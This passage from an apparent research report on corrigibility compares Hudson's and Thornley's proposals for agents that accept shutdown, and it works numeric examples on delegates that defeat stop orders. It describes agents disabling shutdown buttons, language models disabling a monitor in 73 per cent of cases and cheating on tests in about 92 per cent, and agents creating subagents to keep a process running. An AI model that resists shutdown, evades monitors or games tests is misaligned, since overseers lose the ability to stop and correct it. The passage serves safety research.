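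Turner's reply is persuasive about dilution. Twenty delegates change the result from "stopped" to "running" just as one does, so a measure of the total change is the same however many there are. But the reply doesn't settle the problem of delegation, because Armstrong's examples involve a measure that doesn't assign responsibility at all. Designers still have to choose a baseline from before the first delegate existed and count what the delegates can do as well as what the delegator can do.

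### Delegates that accept shutdown

Another gap in all three penalties in the table is that they apply only when a stop order fails, so an agent can avoid them by preventing the operator from giving the order. If doing so lowers the delegator's payoff by 0.2, the process keeps running and the delegator receives 0.80, more than it would from any option in the table (calculated here).

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an agent on a grid. On its way to a target, the agent must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent from refusing a request, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back over the tile to trigger one.

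Hudson's solution is to change the agent's goal so that it has no reason to avoid shutdown or correction through channels that its designers have chosen. Such a goal is called corrigible. The agent first gets an option to refuse any request at no cost. The designers then estimate Q(s, a₀), the value under the original goal of taking action a in situation s while refusing all requests. The new reward is

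Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts requests, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses them,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, and receives it on choosing the action, before the consequences follow.

For example, suppose the direct route is worth 10 without a shutdown, the detour is worth 9, and the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time. If the agent is not allowed to refuse, the direct route is worth only 5 under the original goal, so the agent takes the detour to press the button. Under the new goal with δ = 0.1, going directly is worth 10.1 if the agent accepts requests and 10 if it refuses, while the detour is worth at most 9.1 (figures calculated for this report). The agent therefore goes directly and accepts any shutdown request.

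This also removes the reason to create redundant delegates against a stop order. The reward is calculated as if the agent could refuse the order without losing anything, so delegates whose only use is to defeat it add nothing. With the usual figures, the new reward is 1 + δ without them and 0.68 + δ with 32 of them (calculated for this report). The designers don't have to measure anyone's responsibility. But the margin depends on how much the delegates reduce the agent's reward, and Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage preventing requests when doing so involves no such loss. An agent might also create delegates because they are useful for its task, and these could defeat a stop order as a side effect.

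Hudson therefore extends the method to agents that the first agent creates, and to any agents those create. The first agent's imagined option to refuse requests now covers these agents too, so it loses nothing by making them corrigible. The goal also penalizes every action that creates a non-corrigible agent. The penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values possible under the agent's original goal, so no gain under that goal can offset it. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is corrigible and passes corrigibility on to the created agents.

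Redundancy cannot dilute this penalty, because it applies in full to each forbidden act of creation, even if nineteen other delegates would have been enough. But the proof relies on a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. Hudson does not settle on a general definition of such actions, but suggests that training a neural network on a non-corrigible goal could serve as an approximation for now. That approximation would not cover hiring an agent that already exists.

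The experiments covered only single agents. In one, three language models wrote code for tests they could pass only by cheating, knowing that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the instructions explained how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. This fell to 1 per cent when the prompt contained a corrigible version of the goal. The models still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks, so the change made them easier to stop but did not improve their goal.

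Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that end in shutdown after the same length of time. Together with other conditions, this implies that an agent never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and falls short of full corrigibility.

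Asked whether such an agent would create others that resist shutdown, Thornley concedes that this structure of preferences alone does not guarantee that it wouldn't. The agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough for every possible shutdown time. He adds two reasons for optimism. The easiest way to make a new agent is to copy oneself, and the copies would be as willing to shut down as the original. To make a different kind, the agent would probably have to run a training process, which humans could notice more easily, especially since the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide it.

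His concession applies to the stop order. Suppose the delegator gains 1 if the process is still running after its own shutdown, and it can ensure this by creating two delegates, losing 0.01 for each. By this report's calculation, it gains a net 0.98 from creating them whether its shutdown comes early or late, so being neutral about its own shutdown gives it no reason not to create them. Copying helps only if the copies are willing to let the process stop, as well as to be shut down themselves.

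*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, updated in October 2026, reports results from training agents on a grid and four language models for this neutrality. The training used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same shutdown time. The language models also faced choices unlike those in training. In one, a model could raise the chance of a later shutdown from 35 to 75 per cent by accepting work that scored two points lower whether shutdown came earlier or later. The share of answers in which a model accepted a lower score to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with this reward than with ordinary fine-tuning. The training targeted each model's attitude to its own shutdown, so it did not test a responsibility penalty. Mu and Najib's agents face such a penalty, but only in a calculation of stable strategies, not in training.

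Even if every delegate accepts shutdown, a stop order can still fail when it has to reach many delegates separately. If the order has a 99 per cent chance of reaching each delegate, independently of the others, the chance that at least one misses it is 18 per cent with 20 delegates and 95 per cent with 300 (calculated here). When one running delegate is enough to keep the process going, these are also the chances that the order fails. The operator could avoid this by giving delegates permission to run only for short periods, so that any delegate that loses contact stops by default.
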